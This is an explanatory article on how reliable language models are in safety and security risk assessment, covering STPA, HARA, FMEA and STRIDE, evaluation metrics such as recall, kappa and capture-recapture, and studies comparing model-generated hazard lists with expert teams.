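# Language models in risk assessment pipelines: how reliable they are and what human experts should do

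## What is a risk assessment pipeline, and where do language models enter it?

Risk assessment identifies how a product, a plant or a piece of software could cause harm, before anything has gone wrong, and which harms deserve attention first. Safety engineers do it for cars, aircraft and chemical plants, security teams do it for software, and makers of medical devices do it under an international standard. Traditionally, a group of experts works from a diagram of the system and fills in a table. Since 2023, researchers have tried giving parts of this work to large language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and answer written instructions (prompts).

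A risk assessment pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps: describe the system, identify the risks, score them, rank them, propose mitigations, and review the result. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a mistake in an early step can affect every later one. ISO's risk management standard for medical devices, *Medical devices* (2019), similarly notes that the inputs to one process are generally the outputs of others.

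### The steps, with a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer discharged patients' questions about their medication. (The hospital and all its numbers are invented.) The team first writes a short description of the system from the design documents. Patients type questions on their phones, a language model answers from the hospital's drug leaflets, and a pharmacist is on call during office hours. The description should also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is ISO's term for use that the maker did not intend but could easily predict, such as a parent asking about a dose for a child. If the description leaves that out, the people doing the later steps have no reason to think about children's doses.

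The team uses the description to list hazards. A hazard is a state or event of a system that can lead to harm, and harm is the injury or damage itself. One hazard here is that the chatbot recommends a dose without any information about the patient's other medicines. Harm occurs when a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen for her back, takes the standard adult dose the chatbot recommends, and bleeds internally. The warfarin is not a hazard of the chatbot, because the chatbot's designers cannot control who takes it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this distinction with a nuclear plant, where engineers can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the wind that carries it towards a town.

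Scoring means judging the likelihood and severity of each hazard on the list. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, say once in 50,000 conversations, and severity is how bad it would be. ISO defines risk as the combination of the two. The ranking step then puts the scored risks in order and marks the point above which the hospital has to act. The hospital decides where that point lies. ISO requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels.

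A mitigation is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. The team decides to connect the chatbot to patients' medication records and to pass every question about combining drugs to the pharmacist. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. For instance, a patient may take aspirin from the supermarket, which appears in no record. The mitigation has also created a new hazard, because a stranger might now be able to read a patient's prescriptions through the chatbot. ISO has a separate clause for risks that arise from the control measures themselves, so the team has to reopen its list of hazards. At the end, the team sends the whole file to a reviewer, who has the authority to accept it or return it.

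### STPA, HARA, FMEA and STRIDE

Few organisations invent their own way of finding and scoring risks. Four established methods recur throughout the research on language models.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draw the control structure, and then look for commands that would be unsafe if given, withheld, mistimed or wrongly prolonged. Finally they work out what could cause each one. Leveson and Thomas insist on stating the context, since a brake command that an aircraft needs on landing is dangerous during takeoff. A line for the chatbot, with the five parts that they prescribe (source, type, control action, context, link to hazards), could be:

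> The chatbot / does not provide / a referral to the pharmacist / when the patient mentions a blood thinner / [Hazard 1].

Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA) belongs to ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers take a malfunction and a driving situation, describe the hazardous event, and rate its severity, the exposure (how often the situation occurs) and the controllability (how well people can still avert the harm). As Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, explain, the ratings need expert judgement, while a lookup table in the standard turns them into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from QM, the lowest class, through A to D. With invented ratings:

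A car waiting at a zebra crossing produces unintended drive torque and rolls into a pedestrian. This hazardous event is rated severity 3, exposure 3 and controllability 2, which gives it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of B.

STRIDE is a checklist for threat modelling, the search for ways an attacker could harm a system. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* the analyst looks for these threats at each element of a data-flow diagram and at its interactions. The connection to the medication records would produce an entry like this one:

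> Information disclosure / medication record / a caller who knows a patient's name and date of birth obtains her list of prescriptions.

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is a table. A team goes through the parts of a product or the stages of a process, writes down how each could fail and with what effect, and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means that nobody is likely to catch the failure before it does harm. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, by which the team sorts the table:

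risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer ignores the patient's other medicines | Internal bleeding | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Answer uses terms that the patient misreads | Skipped doses | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 |
| Answer gives the wrong pharmacy opening hours | Wasted journey | 2 | 9 | 6 | 108 |

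By this arithmetic, a possible death ties with a wasted journey, and both rank below the skipped doses. The scores are ordinal, meaning they only put failures in order. The step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and a severity of 10 is not twice a severity of 5. If the team relabelled the ten severity levels with their squares (1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100), the failures would stay in the same order of severity, but the order of their products could change. The ignored medicines would now score 81 × 2 × 6 = 972 and the misread terms 16 × 5 × 6 = 480, which reverses their ranking. Smaller problems are that the formula gives the three factors equal weight for no stated reason, and that a product of 120 can come from 24 different combinations of scores. Teams probably still use the product because an FMEA can run to hundreds of lines and they have to start somewhere.

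The choice of method matters for a system like the chatbot. FMEA starts from a failure, but in the warfarin case every component may have worked as its designers intended. STPA covers such cases because it defines hazards as unsafe states, whatever their cause.

### Four uses of a model

A language model can enter a risk assessment pipeline in at least four ways, and results for one do not apply to the others.

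The simplest arrangement is a single prompt. Someone pastes in a description of the chatbot, asks for a risk assessment and gets back a finished document. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested an arrangement close to this in an early case study. They gave ChatGPT brief instructions that named an automatic emergency brake and the STPA method, and compared this with schemes in which experts and the model repeatedly exchanged material. With a single prompt, all the steps of the pipeline still happen in some sense, but nobody can inspect or correct the description before the model uses it to score risks.

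A model can also fill one step of a fixed pipeline while people or ordinary software do the rest. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had a model suggest lines of inquiry for a human analyst to consider, and tested this on several versions of a water heater. In HARA, the natural step for a model is rating. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes *LASAR*, a tool by Hillen and colleagues that proposes severity, exposure and controllability ratings to the safety engineer and gives reasons for them. A model can also fill several steps. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of AI agents, uses a model to interpret the context of an action, suggest which kinds of risk apply and score them, and it allows humans to review the suggestions and scores. Rodis (2026), in *Towards automated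 data analysis*, separates the steps further by opening a new session with the model at every stage, so that failed prompts and discarded drafts from one stage cannot influence the next. A human supervisor checks what passes between stages.

In a multi-agent system, several agents with assigned roles divide the work. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025), which concerns faults in running computer systems, defines an agent as just one call to a model with a specialised prompt. One agent diagnoses the fault, another plans the repair and a third assesses the risks of that plan. All three use the same small model. *Aegis* (2024) uses a multi-agent system for car safety, with agents in different roles working on the HARA, the safety requirements and the test plan for an emergency brake.

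Finally, models can run the whole process, using tools such as searches and databases and deciding what to do next. In Quan's *AutoMARS* (2026), a system for supply chain risks, a manager agent reads the user's question, draws up a plan and chooses which specialist agents to activate. The specialists investigate with their own tools, and the loop ends when a reflection agent accepts the assessment. *HARNESS* (2025), built for hazardous work sites of the US Department of Energy, also has a central agent, which coordinates document retrieval, failure analysis and the matching of hazards to controls. *ASTRIDE* (2025) claims to fully automate threat modelling from a diagram for applications built on AI agents, and adds a seventh category to STRIDE for agent-specific attacks. People can still be involved in this kind of automation. *ThreatForest* (2026) automatically generates threats and attack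 trees, which security teams can feed into their existing reviews.

Unlike a multi-agent system in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps, this one lets a manager agent choose them. An auditor therefore can't know in advance which steps will run, and has to check whether the manager agent left out one that mattered.

### A multi-agent design, step by step

Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, describe a risk management design that shows the division of labour clearly. It starts with several agents, each representing a technical, organisational, financial or legal point of view. For the hospital chatbot, each agent would receive the same project description and list risks without seeing the others' lists. The technical agent might list answers based on outdated leaflets as a risk, and the legal agent might list liability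 for a wrong dose.

The next step merges the lists. Overlapping or synonymous risks become one entry, but the merged list should still preserve the variety of viewpoints. This takes care, because risks that need different mitigations can look like duplicates on a quick read, such as "wrong dose for a child" and "wrong dose for a patient with kidney disease".

Every agent then scores every risk on the merged list, including those it did not propose, for probability and impact on the project. The scale can be numerical or low, medium and high. The system combines the scores into one figure per risk and sorts the risks by it. If the scales are ordinal, the objection to the FMEA product applies here too. The last step is a statistical check for outliers and systematic differences between the viewpoints. If the legal agent rates the impact of a privacy leak at 5 and the other three rate it at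 2, a person can see the disagreement and look into it.

Jansen and Pehlke favour this design because the lists, merged entries and scores can all be inspected, even though nobody can follow what happens inside the model. They recommend giving the agents access to current project documents, and they warn that an invented fact can still spread through the chain. Their experiments concern other processes (a method for comparing options, a sensitivity analysis and two-player games), so the risk management design remains untested. The outlier check also cannot catch a risk that every agent misses, because it only compares scores for risks on the list. If all the agents run on one model and that model overlooks children's doses, all four lists will omit that risk, and no adjustment of the scoring would reveal it.

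### Why organisations want this, and what they may not see

The first reason to use language models is that traditional methods take a lot of expert time. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends inviting developers, testers, product owners and security specialists to take part in threat modelling, and an FMEA in a hospital usually involves several meetings of a similarly broad group. Qi and colleagues point out that every step of STPA depends on expert knowledge, and that analysts' subjective opinions can make the results inconsistent. Smaller organisations may not have such experts, so *AegisShield* (2025) presents a tool meant to make threat modelling accessible to more people.

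The other reason to use language models is speed. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) compares the time required and the coverage of traditional and AI-driven HARA. Rodis used Gemini 3.0 Pro to estimate the risk of electricity theft in Greece and reports that no process in the pipeline ran for more than three minutes. That figure excludes the supervisor's work, and he had to revise his prompts several times, once because a generated script needed too much memory and once because the first merged report gave no risk estimate for individual accounts.

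Savings of this kind and a model's false alarms are easy to count, but the risks a model misses are harder to notice. If the draft for the hospital lists forty risks and one is that the chatbot might administer an injection, the pharmacist can strike it out in seconds. If the draft omits the risk of parents asking on behalf of children, she has to think of it herself to notice the gap, which is the work the model was supposed to save her. A missing risk also doesn't get scored, ranked or mitigated. Diemert and Weber write that an inadequate analysis results in hazards that are both unknown and unmitigated.

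Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten system-level hazards, partly because an overlong list makes it harder to see what is missing. A language model can produce forty as easily as ten. Deleting a false alarm takes only seconds, but false alarms also use up the attention a reviewer needs to spot omissions.

Qi and colleagues sort risks by whether they fall within the human analysts' knowledge, the model's, both, or neither. A model can help most with risks that are well documented in general but that the analysts overlooked in the system being assessed. The analysts are responsible for identifying risks peculiar to a new application, because the model's training data may contain nothing about them. For risks outside both the analysts' and the model's knowledge, a second review of the draft by the same people and model is unlikely to be enough.

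## How can anyone tell whether a risk assessment is good?

A good risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and puts the worst risks first. Both are hard to check because there is seldom a set of correct answers to compare against. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, contrasts the field with programming, where compiling code or running a test gives a clear pass or fail.

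Nobody can verify before deployment that a list of hazards is complete. Some failures become known only through incidents, often years after engineers have settled the design, and companies tend to keep their incident records private for fear of liability. The correct severity rating also depends on the setting. In Siddique's example, a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised assembly cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning signal. Finally, competent experts disagree. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) for the same system, and does not see this as a defect to be removed.

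Studies of language models therefore compare the models' output with a substitute for the truth, usually a list or verdict from experts, so their results can only be as good as that substitute.

### Recall, precision and agreement

Suppose that experts list 20 risks for the hospital chatbot, a model lists 30, and 12 risks are on both lists. The experts' list serves as the reference analysis. Recall is the share of real risks that the model found, and precision is the share of its reported risks that are real:

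recall = 12 / 20 = 0.60

precision = 12 / 30 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.48

In both definitions, "real" means "on the experts' list". If some of the model's 18 extra entries are risks that the experts overlooked, its true precision is higher than 0.40. If there are risks that neither the experts nor the model listed, its true recall is probably lower than 0.60.

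Scoring needs different measures because serious hazards are usually rare. Suppose experts label 100 hazards, 90 as minor and 10 as serious. Model A also labels 10 as serious, but only 4 of those are ones the experts labeled serious. Model B labels everything as minor. Model B agrees with the experts on 90 hazards and Model A on only 88, even though Model B misses every serious hazard.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
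|---|---|---|
| Same label as the experts | 88 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| F1 for "minor" | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| F1 for "serious" | 0.40 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0 |

By simple agreement the useless model wins. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of the classes, so the ten serious hazards count as much as the ninety minor ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

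kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Model A, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33. For Model B, chance agreement is 0.90, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Repeatability is how consistently the same assessor reaches the same result from the same input. If two runs of a model produce 30 risks each and share 24 of them, 80% of each list recurs. Repeatability does not measure correctness, because a model that omits children's doses in every run is perfectly repeatable on that point. Combining the runs by vote would not correct the omission.

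### How far human experts agree

A recall of 0.60 may be better than a second team of experts would have managed, even if it sounds mediocre. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) reports a rare direct test, in which two teams from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust carried out the same FMEA in parallel. Each team included doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff. The FMEA covered the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Both teams worked under the same ground rules, and the team leader and facilitator stayed out of the discussion.

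The teams described the process of care in much the same way but identified mostly different possible failures. Each team listed 50, and only 17 appeared on both lists. If either list were the reference analysis, the other team would score 0.34 for both recall and precision, which would look like a failure if a language model had produced the list.

The scores differed even more. For the 17 failures that both teams listed, the risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 in one team and 4,518 in the other. A hospital that acted on every failure with a score of 168 or more would have tackled 3 failures from one list and 34 from the other. Harsher scoring alone does not explain the gap, because no failure appeared in both teams' top five. The teams made 26 and 39 recommendations and agreed on nine.

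Shebl suspects that the make-up of the teams played a part. One team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The other had four pharmacists and put two pharmacy reviews into its flow chart. The 0.34 figure comes from only two teams and one process, so it can't be taken as a general measure of human performance, but it does show how much the result can depend on who is on the team.

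Few organisations will learn what a second team would have found, because a second FMEA takes so much staff time. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate by Shebl's group, based on published hospital studies, of 96 hours of staff time per FMEA (eight people in eight meetings of an hour and a half). *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues) states that HARA, which is used in car safety, also has problems of validity and reliability, and that there have been few attempts to overcome them.

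Security analysts rate software vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They choose values for eight metrics, and a formula turns these into a severity score from 0 to 10. In a larger study, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four vulnerabilities each. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when all raters agree and close to 0 when their answers vary as much as random picks would.

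One of the vulnerabilities was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker leave malicious code on a web page, where it runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. When asked whether the attack requires action by a user, 58% of the raters said yes, and their agreement, measured by Finn's coefficient, was 0.02. The Scope metric records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. Raters split about 60 to 40 on Scope for all five vulnerabilities tested, and no coefficient exceeded 0.08. These are unfavourable cases, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that experienced analysts had called troublesome.

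Individual raters were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of their earlier vulnerabilities again, and 68% changed the severity class of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 67 (57%) stayed in the same class. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate.

That last result complicates Siddique's point about legitimate disagreement, because some disagreement between experts comes from error rather than a difference of perspective. CVSS has official guidance for the cross-site scripting case (the answer is yes, because the victim has to open the page), but about 30% of the participants had never read the documentation.

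Agreement coefficients also need careful interpretation. For an attack that intercepts traffic between two computers, about 60% of raters chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", and Finn's coefficient was 0.75. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, raters split 60 to 40 between "local" and "network", and the coefficient was 0.21. Raters were divided in both cases, but the first coefficient was higher because "network" and "adjacent network" are next to each other on the scale, so the disagreement counts as small.

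A study that compares a model with a single expert cannot separate the model's mistakes from the expert's rating habits, so it needs a second expert who rates the same items independently. If the two experts reach a kappa of 0.4 with each other, a model that also reaches 0.4 with each of them agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, though all three could still be wrong.

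### Reference lists, incident records, ratings and model judges

The most common way to judge a risk assessment is to compare it with an expert reference analysis. This method is concrete, and anyone can recompute the score, but it counts a correct finding that the experts missed as a false alarm. For example, when *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, the models also produced plausible threats that were not in the reference data.

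It helps to check a risk assessment against several reference lists of threats. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with four human baselines, drawn from both novices and experts, for two applications with biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall and worst on expert-level threats, a difference that a single pooled list would have hidden.

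Comparing two lists of risks requires deciding which entries describe the same risk. Mollaeefar and colleagues automated this step with sentence transformers, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. This makes a large benchmark practical and repeatable, but entries with similar wording can describe different risks. For example, the chatbot's wrong doses for children and for kidney patients may lie close together, and a loose matching rule would treat them as one risk and raise the model's recall.

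Incident records provide a check from outside the expert group. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two antibiotic FMEAs with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, which neither team had listed as a failure. A consultant who read the analyses afterwards also noticed that they didn't mention checking for allergies. But incident records have large gaps too. The paper cites a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patient records, so a lack of reported incidents doesn't show that an analysis was complete.

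Experts can also rate how useful each entry is. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues criticize most evaluations for relying on precision and recall, which do not measure whether a description is useful. For example, a conventional tool produces "User can be spoofed", while a language model can describe an attacker who holds a photograph of the user up to the face recognition camera. Both might match the same reference entry, but the second gives a developer much more to act on. Verreydt and colleagues want descriptions that point to the design flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system. Some of their examples do not meet these criteria, such as a "threat" that was actually an instruction to log all login attempts.

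Usefulness ratings don't measure what an assessment leaves out, because experts rate only the entries they are shown. Forty well-written entries can all earn high marks even if the assessment omits children's doses.

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can apply the same marking scheme to thousands of hazard lists, far more than a panel of safety engineers would agree to grade. But it may favour the longer of two answers, the one presented first, or text in the style of its own model family, and a small change in the instructions can shift its marks. Researchers can test for some of these effects by swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them with sentences that add no information.

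Blind spots that the judge shares with the model it grades are harder to deal with. Both may have learnt from much the same text, and if neither connects a medication chatbot with worried parents, the judge will give full marks to a list that leaves them out. Giving the judge a reference list solves that problem but brings back the gaps in the list. At a minimum, experts should grade a sample of the same outputs, so that readers can compare how closely the judge agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with each other. Wu and colleagues validated the judge they used in *SAFARI*, but a validation for car hazards does not carry over to hospital chatbots.

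### Applications with flaws planted in advance

Security researchers can avoid part of this problem by using applications that programmers have deliberately built with flaws. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two such applications in a test from May 2026. Their list has 7 known vulnerabilities for AzureGoat, a cloud application, and 63 for VulnBank, a mock bank, 10 of which concern its AI customer support.

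ThreMoLIA's developers compared their tool, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the list of known vulnerabilities. An expert marked a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat from a tool described it or the condition that made it exploitable. Coverage, a form of recall, is the share of known vulnerabilities that a tool covered.

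| Application | Tool and input | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, data-flow diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with added documentation | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with further documentation | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the two documented results merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |
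| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in the AI customer support, which is unsurprising because it relies on a library of conventional threats. Of the other 53 vulnerabilities, the merged ThreMoLIA result still covered more, with 48 against 35 for Microsoft's tool. Extra documentation did not always help, since the second addition lowered coverage by two vulnerabilities.

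The planted flaws certainly exist, whereas no one can be sure that every threat on a reference list is real. But coverage doesn't penalise false alarms, so a tool could raise its score by listing as many threats as possible. Vague entries also help, because a generous expert could match "an attacker gains unauthorised access" to a dozen vulnerabilities. Adamov and colleagues say that a language model removes invented threats before the report is final, and that listing a valid threat without a matching vulnerability is not an error in threat modelling. That is fair, but the paper gives no error rate for the filter, which is itself a model judge.

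The test has other limitations. The researchers tested their own tool, on only two applications. Its best VulnBank figure merges two results, while Microsoft's tool ran only once. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise the architecture. Most of the flaws are of well-documented types, so the test provides little evidence about hazards peculiar to a new system. No human team analysed the same diagrams, so nobody knows whether 58 of 63 is better than experts would do.

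### Estimating the risks that everyone missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many risks two assessors have both missed.

In the chatbot example, the experts' 20 risks are the marked fish. The model found 12 of them, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the risks there are, its own 30 risks make up 60% of the total:

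estimated total = 20 × 30 / 12 = 50

on at least one list = 20 + 30 − 12 = 38

estimated missing = 50 − 38 = 12

This only works if every entry is a real risk and the matching is right. If six of the model's unshared entries are false alarms, the estimated total falls to 20 × 24 / 12 = 40. With those six entries kept, but only 10 matches accepted by a stricter reader instead of 12, the estimate rises to 60. The false alarms therefore need to be removed and the matches checked before anyone estimates the total.

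The calculation also assumes that the two assessors find risks independently, so that a risk on the experts' list is no more likely than any other to be on the model's. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose there are 15 more risks that neither the experts nor the model could have thought of. The true total would then be 65, but the estimate would still be 50 because the numbers 20, 30 and 12 would not change.

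The formula underestimates the total even when no risk is invisible, if some risks are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 25 obvious risks, of which each side finds 80%, and 100 obscure ones, of which each side finds 10%. Each list then has 20 + 10 = 30 entries. If the two sides' finds are independent within each group, the overlap is 16 + 1 = 17. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 17, or about 53, when the true total is 125.

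The VulnBank results can be used to check capture-recapture, because the total is known to be 63 vulnerabilities. ThreMoLIA covered 54 with one set of documents and 52 with the other, and the merged result covered 58. If merging simply combined the two lists, they shared 48. Capture-recapture then estimates a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which suggests that the merged result missed almost nothing, but it missed five. The method assumes that the two assessments are independent, and two runs of one tool on one model are far from independent.

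For the two hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures, against 83 on the combined lists. About 64 would remain unfound, and the estimate could not show that omitted doses were among them. The estimate can also be too high if experts who know the hospital tend to find different failures from a model trained on textbooks. An underestimate seems more likely when the experts have read the same textbooks the model was trained on.

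This calculation is useless if the experts see the model's list before they write their own. Suppose they receive 30 risks, delete two and add two. Their list then has 30 risks, 28 of them shared with the model's, and the formula gives a total of 30 × 30 / 28, or about 32. The two lists together already contain 32 risks, so the estimate of missing risks is about zero, however many are actually missing.

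## Do models find the hazards of a machine, plant or software system?

A language model can usually list many real hazards from a short description of a system. The share of its entries that are wrong or irrelevant has ranged from almost none to about four fifths, depending on the study. Most of these studies measure some form of precision, and few compare a model's list with an expert's, so there is much less evidence about the hazards that models miss.

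### First tests with STPA

Diemert and Weber described three water heater designs to the version of ChatGPT that was current in January 2023. In the simplest design, a controller turns a heating element on and off according to a thermometer. The more complex designs add valves for the water flowing in and out, and a second feedback loop. For each command, the researchers went through STPA's guide words (provided, not provided, too early, too late and so on) and asked ChatGPT whether the result could be a dangerous event. One of their 78 questions was whether opening the inflow valve too early could bring the outgoing water above 90°C.

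ChatGPT had less to do here than an analyst would. The candidates came from the guide words, and the researchers supplied the dangerous events. They also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events, because it suggested more when they left that out, such as water freezing in the tank. The experiment therefore measures how well the model judges a proposed hazard, but gives little evidence of whether it would have thought of the hazard itself.

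The two researchers graded every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Overall, 35% of the words were correct and useful. Fifty answers contained something useful and 46 contained something wrong, so at least 18 of the 78 contained both. Quality fell as the heater became more complex:

| Water heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Share of incorrect words |
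|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 36% |

The answer about the inflow valve shows why an analyst has to read closely. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but explained that the valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water, when the incoming water actually cools the tank. Anyone who used that explanation to answer a question about an inflow valve that stays shut while the heater is running would probably get it wrong. However, Diemert and Weber found that reading the explanations often gave them new ideas, even when the explanations were incorrect, and their word count does not measure that benefit.

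Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with experts. They took published STPA results for an automatic emergency brake and for a system that adjusts electricity consumption when the grid is under strain, and checked whether ChatGPT found the same unsafe control actions. With a single prompt, it found some that the experts had not listed and missed some that they had. When the researchers went through STPA one step at a time, in five or six exchanges, it found everything on the experts' lists and more, even when they sent the next instruction without examining the previous answer. The best results came when experts analysed each answer and used their own knowledge in the next question. This approach took the most time and skill, and its results depended on the experts as much as on the model.

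Finding everything on these expert lists was not demanding. For the brake command, the published analysis has four entries: no braking, inadequate braking when there is no risk of a collision, braking too late, and braking for too long or too short a time. These are more or less STPA's four categories with the word "brake" inserted, so a model can reproduce them by applying the method, without any knowledge of cars.

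Qi and colleagues also varied the wording of the question for 38 control actions in the electricity system. A prompt built around the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per control action than a general prompt that assigned the model a role and a task. The second difference was barely statistically significant. If it is real, the specialised prompt produced a shorter, more accurate list that left out some correct entries.

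The two studies had different results on complexity. Qi and colleagues found no significant effect of a more detailed control diagram, and their confidence interval rules out a drop of more than about eight percentage points in the share of correct answers between the simplest and the most detailed diagrams. Diemert and Weber found that the share of incorrect words rose by 25 percentage points with complexity. The difference may be because Diemert and Weber's water heater questions required reasoning about where the heat goes, while Qi and colleagues asked for unsafe control actions, which a model can phrase plausibly without working out the physics. Qi and colleagues' comparison also rests on little data, because the simplest diagrams contained only five control actions.

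In 2024, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas assessed STPA results from ChatGPT with GPT-4. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* reports that they found about half of the outputs correct. It also notes that the design handicapped the model, because each prompt contained a single control action and no information about the rest of the system.

### Longer lists and whole worksheets

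In March 2025, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, who developed that framework, removed the handicap by giving GPT-4o a picture of the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with the losses, the hazards and some worked examples. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios (accounts of what could cause an unsafe command or a hazard). People familiar with STPA then graded the entries.

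| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The 49 out of 50 overstates the model's performance, because 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned hazards that did not belong to the wheel brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues took the case from a chapter of the *STPA Handbook* that uses hazards from several systems as examples, and they gave the model all of these hazards. In one of the 22 scenarios, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The graders marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the researchers had defined an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment. Counting the 22 as incorrect leaves 27 good scenarios out of 50, or 54%. That figure may be slightly too low, since a few of the hazards from other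 systems could also apply to an aircraft.

The model did better on the unsafe control actions because each had to name a command from the diagram, which limited the model to the brakes. An easy precaution may be to require every entry to refer to a part of the system that a reviewer can look up.

The test has two other weaknesses. The handbook is public, so GPT-4o may well have been trained on it, as the researchers acknowledge. They also graded only the model's output and did not count how many of the handbook's own unsafe control actions it included.

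In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses on their own, using STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). FRAM describes work as a set of connected functions and looks for ways in which ordinary variations in several of them can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the requested format better. Neither model applied systems thinking, which means reasoning about how the parts of a system affect one another, and neither built on its answers to earlier prompts. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious fault in STPA because the analyst has to trace every unsafe control action to a hazard from the first step.

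Sujan also co-wrote a more favourable study, *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, with Slater and Crumpton. They worked through examples from healthcare and aviation in conversation with ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini), and concluded that models offer safety analysts real opportunities. An analyst steered every exchange, whereas Kaya and colleagues tested the models without one. Qi and colleagues saw the same difference between their single prompt and their expert-led exchange, so the two FRAM papers probably do not contradict each other.

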